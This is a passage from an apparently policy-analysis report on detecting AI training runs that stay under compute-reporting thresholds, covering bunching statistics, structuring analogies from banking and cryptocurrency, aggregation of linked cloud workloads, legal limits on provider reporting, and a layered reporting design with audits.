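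None of these figures would reveal a single large training run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 9,700 MWh at 1.4 kW per chip. That is 0.2% of the total in a country whose data centers use 5 million MWh a year. Site-level figures would be more useful, especially for small sites whose electricity use suddenly rose a lot.

### The American bill on data centers above 50 megawatts

A bill in the US Congress would require similar reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June. Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. A 2024 bill would have set up only a voluntary system. The new bill's prospects in the House have improved because Democrats take control in January and Barragán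 sits on one of the committees responsible for it.

The bill would require operators of AI data centers with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. If an operator failed to report, the agency would first ask it to correct this, and could impose a penalty once the report was six months late. The penalty would depend on the size of the site and the length of the delay, but the bill gives no amounts.

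Under the bill, the EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. If operators could use that exception to withhold each site's electricity use, Americans would learn little more than Europeans do now. A narrower exception, such as one covering customers' names but not a site's total energy use, would let outsiders compare sites and check the totals.

The 50-megawatt limit is also far too high for finding training runs. At 1.4 kW per chip, a site just below the limit could hold about 35,700 H100-class chips and would not have to report. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for 11 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A single such run needs about 4.5 megawatts for a quarter, so the EU's limit of 500 kW covers any site that could complete one in that time.

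## Detecting runs that stay just under a threshold

Damson's usage of 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 8% below the threshold, has at least three possible explanations, and each would produce the same report.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary size | Damson needed about that much computing | Plans and trial runs that pointed to this size before anyone considered the threshold |
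| Sized to avoid the duty | Damson would have used more without the rule | A plan that shrank once lawyers had seen it, or run sizes that change whenever the threshold does |
| Part of something larger | Other computing also went into the same model | Other workloads with the same owner, data passing between them, or a finished model too large for the reported compute |

A developer who trains a smaller model to avoid a duty is usually within the law, and the regulator may not mind much because the model really is smaller. But if a run under the EU threshold is part of a larger one, the model may still have crossed the threshold, which covers all the compute used to train it.

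Financial regulators use the term "structuring" for dividing an activity so that each part stays below a threshold. The US definition, reproduced in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*, covers cash transactions made to avoid a report, even if no single bank handles more than $10,000 in a day. It therefore depends on the customer's purpose, which the amounts do not show.

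Being close to the threshold is weak evidence by itself. If customers' compute use were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, about 0.9% of customers would land between 92% and 100% of the threshold by chance. A provider with 1,000 customers would have about nine in Damson's position.

The finished model can sometimes help detect such a run. Suppose Damson releases a model with 100 billion parameters and says that the model processed 2.5 × 10¹³ tokens in training. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so up to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training may have happened somewhere else. But estimates from a model's design and from its hardware can differ by a factor of two when some inputs are guesses, and here they differ by a factor of 1.6. The regulator would have good reason to ask Damson about the difference, but couldn't prove from it that any training happened elsewhere.

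### Measuring bunching

A regulator that can't explain one customer's figure may still be able to show that some customers in a large group are avoiding the threshold. Their figures will pile up just below it, which economists call bunching. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, an introduction to the method, describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. Sort the figures into narrow bins and count the cases in each.
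2. Set aside the bins close to the threshold, where people may have changed their figures.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining bins and extend it across the gap.
4. Subtract the number of cases the curve predicts just below the threshold from the number actually there.

If bin j contains nⱼ cases and the curve predicts eⱼ, the excess is

B = Σ (nⱼ − eⱼ)

added up over the bins just below the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts 100 companies just below a threshold and 100 just above it, but the real numbers are 108 and 92. The excess is 8, and the same number is missing on the other side. This suggests that 8% of the companies that would have been just above the threshold moved below it.

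Researchers estimate how much of the excess could be due to chance by reshuffling the errors of the fitted curve many times and recalculating the excess each time. They also try different curves and different gaps, because a result that depends on one choice is weak evidence.

The method needs two main assumptions. The first is that people move only from above the threshold to below it, and don't come from far away. The second is that the distribution was smooth before anyone reacted to the rule. According to the World Bank's guide, the first assumption is weaker than it sounds, but the second may be fairly strong. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) showed that without any restriction on the underlying distribution, the amount of bunching gives no information about how strongly people's incomes respond to a tax.

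The distribution of training compute may not be smooth even without a threshold. Developers rent chips in large blocks, and many may copy the same model size, so a peak at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could reflect a popular cluster. The method also requires that nothing else make runs bunch near the threshold. Since 10²⁵ is a round number, some developers might choose it, or a figure slightly below it, as a budget for reasons unrelated to the law. If a second law adopted the same threshold, as Anthropic's draft bill would, an analyst could not tell which law developers were avoiding.

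### European companies that stay small

The best evidence on avoiding disclosure comes from private companies in Europe. In most countries there, a small company can publish an abbreviated balance sheet, while a medium-sized one has to reveal more and pay for an audit. A company usually moves up a size class when it exceeds two of the three limits on total assets, sales and number of employees for two years in a row.

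Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, studied 12 countries from 2003 to 2011. They began with about 46.6 million yearly company records and ended with 503,666 figures within 2% of a threshold. They compared how many fell just below and just above the threshold, and checked whether the difference depended on which duties began at that threshold.

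At least 8% of companies that would have been just above a threshold shrank to avoid publishing an income statement. About 4% did so to avoid an audit. Companies avoiding the income statement gave up assets worth about 6.5% of the threshold on average. For a British company in 2006, that could mean selling £182,000 of unpaid invoices at a discount and using the money to pay off debts. Bernard and colleagues put the direct cost at 7% to 9% of a typical company's income.

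The 8% is probably too low. Only about a third of companies just above the limit for assets were subject to the stricter rules, because the rules also depend on the other two measures. If only those companies had a reason to shrink, about 24% of them shrank.

Several checks make it hard to blame the result on something else:

- When Britain raised its asset threshold from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in 2009, the excess at £2.8 million disappeared.
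- Italy, where crossing the threshold brought few extra duties, showed no bunching in assets.
- Bunching at income-statement thresholds was statistically significant only from 2007, when EU rules put company filings online. At audit thresholds, it was significant both before and after.

The third check suggests that companies were hiding from competitors and not from the government, which already had their accounts for tax purposes. Developers should therefore have less reason to stay below a threshold if only a regulator sees their compute reports than if the reports are published, as long as they trust the regulator to keep the reports confidential. But developers might also lose less by staying below a threshold than those companies did. A developer that cuts a planned run by 6% saves money on chips and probably loses little model quality, whereas a company that shrinks gives up part of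 its business.

Bernard and colleagues also faced two problems that coarse compute reports would create. They removed rounded figures because rounding produces false peaks. In some countries, small companies didn't have to publish their sales or number of employees, so any excess below the threshold was hidden. The gap just above it was still visible because companies of that size had to report.

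The European Commission likewise receives compute estimates from developers whose models cross 10²⁵ FLOP, but not from those who stop at 9.2 × 10²⁴. With enough notices, it could look for a shortage of models just above the threshold. A shortage could mean that developers were keeping runs below the threshold, but since they may estimate compute by any reasonable method, it could also mean that some of them chose the method with the lowest result.

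### American reports on cash

Banks and other financial businesses in the United States have reported large cash transactions since the 1970s. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), they must file a report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. They have to add up transactions by or for the same person, so splitting a deposit between two counters on the same day doesn't remove the duty to report it.

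This report resembles a threshold report, and it would miss deposits of $9,000 on two different days. To cover such cases, most financial institutions must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions totaling $5,000 or more if they suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the first report. The minimum is $2,000 for businesses such as money transmitters. No rule defines which patterns are suspicious, so the bank has to judge from its own records, which contain every deposit, however small.

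*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a paper for a conference on money laundering, describes structuring as easy to detect. Screening software picks up the size and frequency of deposits and whether they come through several branches. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice*, says structuring is difficult to detect, but cites a source from 1989, before banks had such software. The two views are also compatible, because a bank can easily spot a pattern in its own accounts and still miss deposits spread over several banks.

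A large number of reports doesn't guarantee that anyone uses them. Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the main government database. The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and removed at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014. A fixed compute threshold could likewise bring in far more reports as computing gets cheaper.

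American authorities want less information about ordinary customers but more about small amounts where they expect crime. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that his department might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That same month, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) described an order that makes some businesses in Texas and New Mexico report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000.

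### Cryptocurrency trades below 1,000 dollars or euros

GAO's figures do not show how many people keep their cash below $10,000. Nershi could measure this for cryptocurrency because exchanges publish their trades. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, called for exchanges to check the identity of customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries adopted this threshold, while others required checks on everyone or had no rule yet.

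Nershi collected about 150 million trades over two months in 2020 and analyzed those on 22 exchanges. For each group of exchanges, she counted trades worth 750 to 1,250 dollars or euros in bins of 10, left out the bins covering the 100 dollars or euros just below the threshold, and fitted a curve to the rest. She repeated the test at 500 and 1,500, two round numbers with no legal importance.

Exchanges with the 1,000 threshold had significantly more trades just below it than expected in five of the six combinations of cryptocurrency and currency. Exchanges that checked everyone or nobody had no such excess. Trades just below the threshold became more common in the British Virgin Islands, which introduced it during the study, but not on unregulated exchanges.

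Nershi's estimates of 2 to 8 correspond to about 20% to 80% more trades than expected in the range below the threshold, not two to eight times as many, as she describes them. In her formula, an estimate of 1 means an excess equal to the number of trades in one average bin, and the range contains ten bins. Some exchanges also had an excess below 500, where no rule applied, so round numbers can produce a similar pattern without any law.

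Many customers in this study apparently avoided the check, even though they had little to gain because it was free and required only once. Nershi notes that her method cannot show whether any individual trade was an attempt to avoid screening. This limitation would be much more serious for a regulator with only a few customers to examine.

### Why a few large customers are not enough

Bernard and colleagues could detect an 8% response because they had hundreds of thousands of cases. To see how many a regulator would need, suppose that equal numbers of customers would naturally fall just below and just above the threshold. If 8% of those above it move down, 54% of the group end up below. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false finding, the number of cases needed is

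N ≈ [(1.64 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.04]² ≈ 960

All 960 customers have to be close to the threshold. If customers are again equally common in each factor of ten from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, only 0.43% fall within 2% of 10²⁵, so the regulator would need data on about 220,000 customers to get 960 that close.

Detecting a much stronger response, in which half of the customers just above the threshold moved below it, would take only 23 cases within 2% of the threshold. Finding that many would still take about 5,300 customers. The AI Accountability Lab counts 126 models that have an EU training-data summary or should have one. On the same assumption, fewer than one of them would be within 2% of 10²⁵ FLOP.

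The regulator could include more cases by comparing wider bands on either side of the threshold, but wider bands give misleading results when small customers outnumber large ones. Suppose the number of customers above a given amount of compute halves each time that amount doubles. There would then be twice as many customers between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP as between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵, even if nobody was avoiding the 10²⁵ threshold. With bands that extend only 2% either side of the threshold, the difference would be about 4%. Fitting a curve to the distribution can correct for this, but the wider the bands, the more the result depends on the choice of curve.

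The reporting format can also make bunching impossible to measure. Tenfold bands put Cedar and Damson in the same band, so the report doesn't show how many customers are close to the threshold. Noise with a scale of 10²⁴ FLOP moves half of all figures by more than 0.69 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over three times the width of a 2% band, so it flattens any narrow peak.

Several quarters of reports on Damson still cover only one company, so they don't solve the problem of small numbers, but they can provide evidence about Damson itself. Suppose its usage normally varies over a fourfold range, with the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at the top, and is spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. It would then land between 90% and 100% of the threshold in about 7.6% of quarters. If each quarter's usage was independent of the last, four such quarters in a row would happen by chance about once in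 30,000 times.

Banks use similar reasoning when they look at how often a customer deposits slightly less than $10,000. For compute, the test would work only with exact figures or narrow bands, and only for customers whose usage varies. A company that rents the same 3,000 chips every quarter would also stay near 92% of the threshold without trying to evade it.

### Adding up linked workloads

If a run is part of a larger activity, the regulator needs to find the other parts and add them up, which doesn't require statistics about other customers. Heim and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward within one provider, even if the parts run in different data centers, because the provider can see all of them. If the parts are split across several providers, someone has to combine the providers' records. Ansari likewise describes detection as challenging if providers do not share information.

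Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose rules for deciding which workloads to examine together. The rules use these inputs:

| Input | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Shows which workloads have the same owner |
| Declared purpose | Records whether the customer describes the work as training |
| Total operations | Allows the regulator to compare the combined amount with the threshold |
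| Operations per second | Shows whether the work is fast enough to train a large model in a reasonable time |
| Network bandwidth between machines | Helps to distinguish large-scale training from other work |
| Data exchanged between workloads | Suggests whether simultaneous workloads belong to the same run |

Providers already have most of this information. Seferis and Fist also assume that providers would share it with each other or with a central authority, which would be the harder part politically.

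One proposal for a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations is to examine workloads from 10²⁴ upward. The screening level has to be much lower than the threshold because several smaller workloads may belong to the same run, and a provider that recorded only workloads above 10²⁶ could not add them up. The levels for speed and bandwidth do not need the same reduction, since those quantities do not accumulate over time.

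For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same ratio gives a screening level of 10²³ FLOP. All five customers except Alder used more than that in the quarter. Finding divided runs therefore requires information about many customers whose usage is far below the threshold.

Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions about what providers can record and share, and work through different cases on paper. They report no experiments, so nobody knows how many linked workloads the rules would miss or how many unrelated ones they would connect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treated it as an open question whether providers' records could reliably show that a training workload exceeded a threshold. Seferis and Fist have since made a plausible case that the records could, but measuring the error rates would require a trial on real data-center records.

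### Five workloads under each form of reporting

Suppose that five accounts each used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the quarter to train the same model. Together they used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50% more than the threshold. The table shows what a regulator could work out from only the reports on each account if it knew that the five belonged together.

| Form of report | Report on each account | What the regulator can infer about the sum (FLOP) | Does it show a crossing? |
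|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Threshold flag | 0 | No more than 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Tenfold band | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Twofold band | 2 to 4 × 10²⁴ | 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Noise with a scale of 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ plus noise | About 1.5 × 10²⁵, with a standard deviation of 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Probably |
| Provider-wide total | None | Nothing specific to the five | No |

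The twofold bands work here partly because of where their edges are. If the edges were at 1.9 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest possible sum would be 9.5 × 10²⁴, just below the 10²⁵ threshold, and the regulator could not be sure that the accounts had crossed it. In general, if each band's upper edge is r times its lower edge, the sum of the lower edges is at least 1/r of the true sum. The regulator can therefore be sure of detecting a crossing only when the true sum is at least r times the threshold, which is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for twofold bands and 10²⁶ for tenfold ones. This rule does not cover accounts in the lowest band, which add nothing to the minimum because that band starts at zero.

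With noise, the errors of the five reports partly cancel, but their sum still varies more than a single report. Each has a standard deviation of 1.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the sum has

√5 × 1.41 × 10²⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴

The true sum is 5 × 10²⁴ above the threshold, or about 1.6 standard deviations. A regulator that flags any reported sum above 10²⁵ would miss the five accounts about 6% of the time. It would also flag a group that had used only 7.5 × 10²⁴ about 20% of the time. If it raised its cutoff so that it flagged groups exactly at the threshold no more than 5% of the time, it would catch the five accounts slightly less than half the time.

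A provider-wide total can't help because it doesn't show which customers contributed to it. Individual reports are not much better if they have no names or other information linking them. A provider with 1,000 customers has about 8 trillion possible groups of five, and a great many of them would add up to more than 10²⁵ FLOP by coincidence.

Detection improves greatly if someone adds the exact figures first and blurs only the sum. A threshold report on the combined usage would then be 1, and a tenfold band would run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. With a single draw of noise at the same scale, the chance of missing the crossing would be ½ × exp(−5), or about 0.3%. A provider that hosts all five accounts can do this itself once it knows they have the same owner. If the accounts are with five providers, one organization has to receive the exact figure from each.

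Linking accounts by owner can also cause false alarms. If a company's five research teams each used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a separate model, their combined total could raise an alarm even though no model came near the threshold. The regulator would have to ask what each team had trained, or look for evidence that the workloads had exchanged data or built on each other's results.

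## Combining the forms: who sees which figure, and when

Somebody has to add up exact figures to find a divided run, but it doesn't have to be the regulator, and nobody has to publish the result. A provider could keep the exact totals, send an authority a range and give the public only a yearly count of threshold crossings. How much detail each recipient should get depends on what they can do with it and what happens if it leaks.

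### Coarse reports limit the damage

Suppose an authority's file on Elm leaks to a competitor. If the file contains the exact figure of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the competitor can estimate that Elm spent about $83 million on computing that quarter, at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. If the file shows only that Elm passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the competitor learns that Elm spent at least $14 million.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each authority has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 28 authorities (one for each EU country, plus the AI Office) is 1 − 0.99²⁸ ≈ 25%.

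Governments could also misuse the figures even if they never leak. Heim and colleagues warn that states competing over AI would have strong incentives to do so. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services when directed, and US orders in 2022 for access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

Providers may resist detailed reporting as well. A US proposal to make them verify every foreign customer's identity drew criticism over privacy and the competitiveness of American cloud companies. But companies can resist publication more strongly than reporting. The secrecy clause for European data centers, for example, kept site-level figures from the public but not from the EU's database.

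Cost is a weaker argument for coarse reports. A provider has to calculate the exact total before it chooses a band or adds noise, so a coarse report saves it almost nothing. Any savings go mainly to the recipient, who needs less secure storage and fewer vetted staff.

### Exact figures allow checks

If Elm used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but tells a regulator that it used 1.1 × 10²⁵, the regulator can detect the discrepancy from the provider's exact figure but not from a tenfold band, because both numbers fall in the same band. The regulator can also add up exact figures without losing information, whereas bands and noise can hide a run divided among five accounts.

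Customers close to the threshold may prefer exact figures too. With noise at a scale of 10²⁴ FLOP, Damson has a 22% chance of being falsely flagged. Reporting a band from 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP leads to questions that could be partly resolved with an accurate total. A regulator with exact figures can treat a customer at 51% of the threshold differently from one at 99%.

Both sides can accept all this arithmetic and still disagree, because they differ on how far they trust the recipient to keep exact figures safe and use them properly. Let G be the yearly value of the extra detection, p the yearly chance of a leak or misuse, and L the loss this would cause. Exact reports are then worth having if

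G > p × (L for exact figures − L for coarse figures)

If leaking the exact figure would cost Elm $50 million more than leaking the coarse one, the expected extra loss is $0.5 million a year at p = 1% and $10 million at p = 20%. There is no long record of compute reporting from which to estimate p.

### Leaving the detail with the provider

Heim and colleagues propose a compromise in which regulators could get high-level usage data on request, while detailed records would stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case required them. The provider already has most of these records for billing, so the arrangement would create few new copies, although keeping them longer would increase their exposure.

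The provider could also do some of the checking. In one of Heim and colleagues' examples, a customer explains that it trained several small models rather than one large one. The provider compares the explanation with its records and refers the case for investigation only if they don't match.

Erben and colleagues would have the developer give the regulator much more, including the number and type of chips, expected utilization and two separate estimates of compute. The regulator could then check a declaration itself without first needing a reason for suspicion. But it would also have to protect this information, because a thief could use it to work out the developer's budget and perhaps the size of its model.

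The two approaches complement each other because one relies on the developer's account and the other on the provider's records. Erben and colleagues point out that providers could verify usage without access to proprietary information. A provider could confirm whether a declared figure is consistent with its own. If a developer declared 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the provider's records implied 2.6 × 10²⁵, the provider would say yes, and the regulator would learn little beyond the declared figure.

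Reporting on foreign customers also requires deciding which government should receive the report. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report customers from allied countries to those countries' own governments, in exchange for some information-sharing with the US government.

### How US law treats usage data and content

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), Lu (2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects encrypted content but probably not usage metrics.

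The difference comes from the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied it to the numbers a suspect had dialed, which the telephone company recorded for its own business purposes. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased compute the same way. Customers who encrypt their data and keep the keys have a better claim to privacy, because the provider can't read it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, arguing that encryption is like writing in code or another language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected.

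The Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held by 6 to 3 that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google. The ruling does not ban police from getting these records, as Macdonald (2026) explains in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*.

The Court reasoned that location data reveal far more than telephone numbers or bank records, and that phone users don't share location data in the normal sense. A record of chip-hours looks much more like a bank record, because it shows what a company bought and the provider needs it to send a bill. The ruling therefore probably leaves Lu's conclusion about usage metrics intact. It may strengthen the conclusion about content, since the Court compared location history to emails and documents that people keep on a company's servers but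 regard as their own.

The Court also said that where the Fourth Amendment applies, the amount of information the government obtains doesn't matter. If a court ever extended that protection to usage records, it would probably cover ranges as well as exact figures.

A statute may prohibit a report that the Constitution allows. American companies are generally not allowed to disclose customers' content or records to the government, according to Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). A reporting system would therefore probably need a law authorizing it.

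Such a law would be legally safer if it covered only what providers already know. Lu warns that when a law forces a company to search its customers' files, courts may treat the company as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. In a case about images of child abuse, a federal appeals court distinguished Google's duty to report images it had found from a duty to look for them.

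Providers could also object that a compulsory report forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts are fairly lenient about commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The objection's strength depends on what the provider must do:

- **Report the customer's name, the dates and the compute used.** Lu expects courts to uphold this.
- **Judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks.** This is partly an opinion, so courts might apply a stricter test.
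- **Write software to defeat customers' encryption.** Lu thinks this would probably be unconstitutional. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it break into an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts could settle the question.

Other jurisdictions have different rules. The EU's main privacy law, for example, protects individuals, so Heim and colleagues expect it to put fewer limits on records about companies.

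### A lower screening level and narrower bands

To see how many more customers would exceed a lower screening level, suppose that 3 of a provider's 1,000 customers use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the number of customers above a given amount doubles each time the amount halves.

| Provider reports customers above (FLOP) | Customers reported | Accounts needed to hide a run just over 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
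| 10²⁵ | 3 | 2 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 30 | 11 |
| 10²³ | 300 | 101 |

Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold slightly above the largest existing models is hard to evade by splitting runs. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers. But a developer could keep a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP below a threshold of 10²⁵ by splitting it between two providers. With a screening level at a tenth of the threshold, the developer would need eleven. Lowering the screening level to 10²³ FLOP would give the authority records on 300 customers, most of whom could never train a large model. The provider could instead examine those smaller workloads itself and report them only if they appeared to be parts of the same run.

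Narrower bands help the authority decide whom to question first. Of the 30 customers above 10²⁴ FLOP, 24 are below 5 × 10²⁴, 3 are between that and the threshold, and 3 are over the threshold. Splitting the band at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore reduces the group just below the threshold from 27 customers to 3, though those three lose some privacy.

### Half-year totals and totals per owner

The 180-day window that catches runs spanning two quarters also helps with bands. If a run uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one quarter and 4 × 10²⁴ in the next, the authority sees only that the first total is between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ and the second is between 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴. The sum could be anywhere from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a yes-or-no answer for the last 180 days, the authority can tell whether the true sum, 1.1 × 10²⁵, was over the threshold.

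The provider should not publish an exact 180-day total every day. The daily change in that total equals the new day's usage minus the usage of the day that drops out. For a new customer, nothing drops out during the first 180 days, so the changes would reveal its exact daily usage. Giving a single answer at the end of each quarter avoids this.

Adding up all accounts with the same owner before choosing which range to report can improve detection and reduce disclosure at the same time, which is unusual. The authority gets one range for the whole company and doesn't see how the work is divided among teams. However, it can be hard to establish who owns an account. Lu lists several ways for a customer to hide its identity, including stolen documents, shell companies and buying an account that somebody else has verified, so ownership checks work better against careless evasion than against a determined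 adversary.

When an owner has accounts at several providers, Heim and colleagues favor privacy-preserving exchanges of records, partly because competitors that share customer data could violate antitrust law.

### Kept records and random audits

Retained records let an investigator reconstruct a run later, for example after an accident or when a model turns out to be more capable than its declared compute suggests. They don't help detect anything on the day of a report, and they disclose nothing new until someone opens them. The provider can send the authority a cryptographic commitment to each exact total at the end of the quarter, so that an auditor who opens a record two years later can tell whether it has been changed.

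Random audits give the provider a reason to report honestly, but the method of selection matters a great deal. If an auditor picks 50 of 1,000 customers at random, the chance of picking one particular customer is only 5%. Picking random chip-hours works much better. The auditor chooses a chip and an hour, asks who was using it, and compares that customer's records with what the provider reported. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3.2% of a quarter's chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips, so the chance of hitting it at least once in 50 draws is

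1 − (1 − 0.032)⁵⁰ ≈ 80%

With 100 draws it is 96%. This method mostly exposes large customers, the ones the regulator cares about, and rarely exposes a customer like Alder. If the run is spread over many accounts, the draws will still include some of them, but the auditor has to discover that they are linked.

Random selection also doesn't imply that a customer is under suspicion. If the authority adds a few customers it suspects to the list, neither those customers nor the provider can tell from the audit alone who the suspects are. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

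### Reports on suspicion

A provider could instead report a customer only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, an option Heim and colleagues also discuss. Almost no customers would be reported, but a report on one of the few who are, who may be innocent, can reveal far more than a band would.

The *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which members of the US House introduced in June, would allow such reports for national security. It would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, said the bill would require providers to verify their users' identities, but the change Gottheimer's office describes would permit reports, not require them. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

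Permission to report removes a legal risk but gives providers little reason to report. At the prices assumed earlier, Elm pays its provider about $83 million a quarter, and a provider that reported Elm could lose that income. The bill also covers only customers associated with foreign adversaries, so it would not help with an American developer hiding a large run. Voluntary reports can therefore supplement screening but not adequately replace it.

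A compulsory version would need an objective trigger that providers can calculate, such as a gap of more than 30% between a customer's declared usage and its chip-hours. If providers instead had to report any customer who may be training a dangerous model, they would have to make a judgment that they may be unable to make without reading encrypted data, which again raises the constitutional problems that Lu describes.

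### One design for Damson and Elm

These elements can form a single system:

1. The provider adds up the exact usage of all accounts with the same owner, for the quarter and for the last 180 days.
2. Two weeks after the quarter ends, it confidentially reports each owner above 10²⁴ FLOP to an ordinary authority. It uses bands with edges at 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and states whether the 180-day total passed 10²⁵.
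3. It sends commitments to the exact totals of all customers, including those it didn't report, and keeps the records for three years.
4. A separate investigator can open a customer's records after a random draw or for a written reason, but can't see code or training data.
5. Once a year, the authority publishes the number of customers above 10²⁵ FLOP in any quarter at all providers together, if there are at least ten.

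Suppose that Damson also used 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the previous quarter and that the national count is 40.

| Recipient | What it sees about Damson | What it sees about Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Public | No name or figure, only the count of 40 | No name or figure, only the count of 40 |
| Ordinary authority | 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in the quarter, more than 10²⁵ in 180 days | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in the quarter and in 180 days |
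| Investigator | 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with accounts, chip types, hours and dates | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the same details |

The authority would also see a band for Cedar but nothing about Alder or Birch. It would start by comparing the reports with developers' notices. If Elm has declared a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and the provider confirms that the figures are consistent, nobody needs to open Elm's records. If Elm has declared nothing, the authority asks whether its usage was one large run or many small jobs.

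Damson gets the same question, because its 180-day total passed the threshold. If it says it ran unrelated projects and the provider's records confirm this, the authority can close the case without learning the figure of 9.2 × 10²⁴. If the records show 3,000 chips running one job for both quarters, Damson may have trained a model with 1.84 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the investigator then has a written reason to open the file.

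The ordinary authority learns less about Elm's quarterly total than about Damson's (2 bits compared with 3.7). That is acceptable if the authority only has to decide whom to question, but an official who wants to rank the largest developers would need another range boundary, perhaps at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The separation between the authority and the investigator is the weakest part of the design. If the investigator could open any file for any reason, the ordinary authority would soon have exact figures for everyone. Requiring a written reason and logging each opening makes this harder, and telling the customer afterward gives it a chance to complain.

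### If the meter is wrong

All these safeguards depend on the provider's original measurements. Suppose the provider assumed 40% utilization for Damson, but the chips reached 50%. Damson's true usage was then 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold, and every recipient has the wrong band. Keeping the chip-hours as well as the FLOP total lets an investigator correct such an honest mistake later.

Fraud is harder to correct. If the provider leaves 16,700 of Elm's 19,300 chips out of its records, Elm's total appears as about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls in the same band as Damson's. The commitment shows only that nobody changed the false total afterward. An auditor who samples chip-hours from the provider's own list will not sample any from the omitted chips.

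Finding the missing chips takes evidence that the provider doesn't control. An auditor can sample chips from the racks, or from a registry of chip sales and transfers, which Heim and colleagues suggest. Electricity records help too, since 16,700 busy chips use about 23 megawatts. Heim and colleagues see a role for whistleblowers, as do Erben and colleagues. Outside evidence matters most when the developer and the provider belong to the same company, because both then gain from a false figure.

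Small understatements are much harder to catch. To make a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP look like Damson's 9.2 × 10²⁴, a provider has to hide only about 420 chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is 0.4% of the total, few enough to pass as idle or broken.
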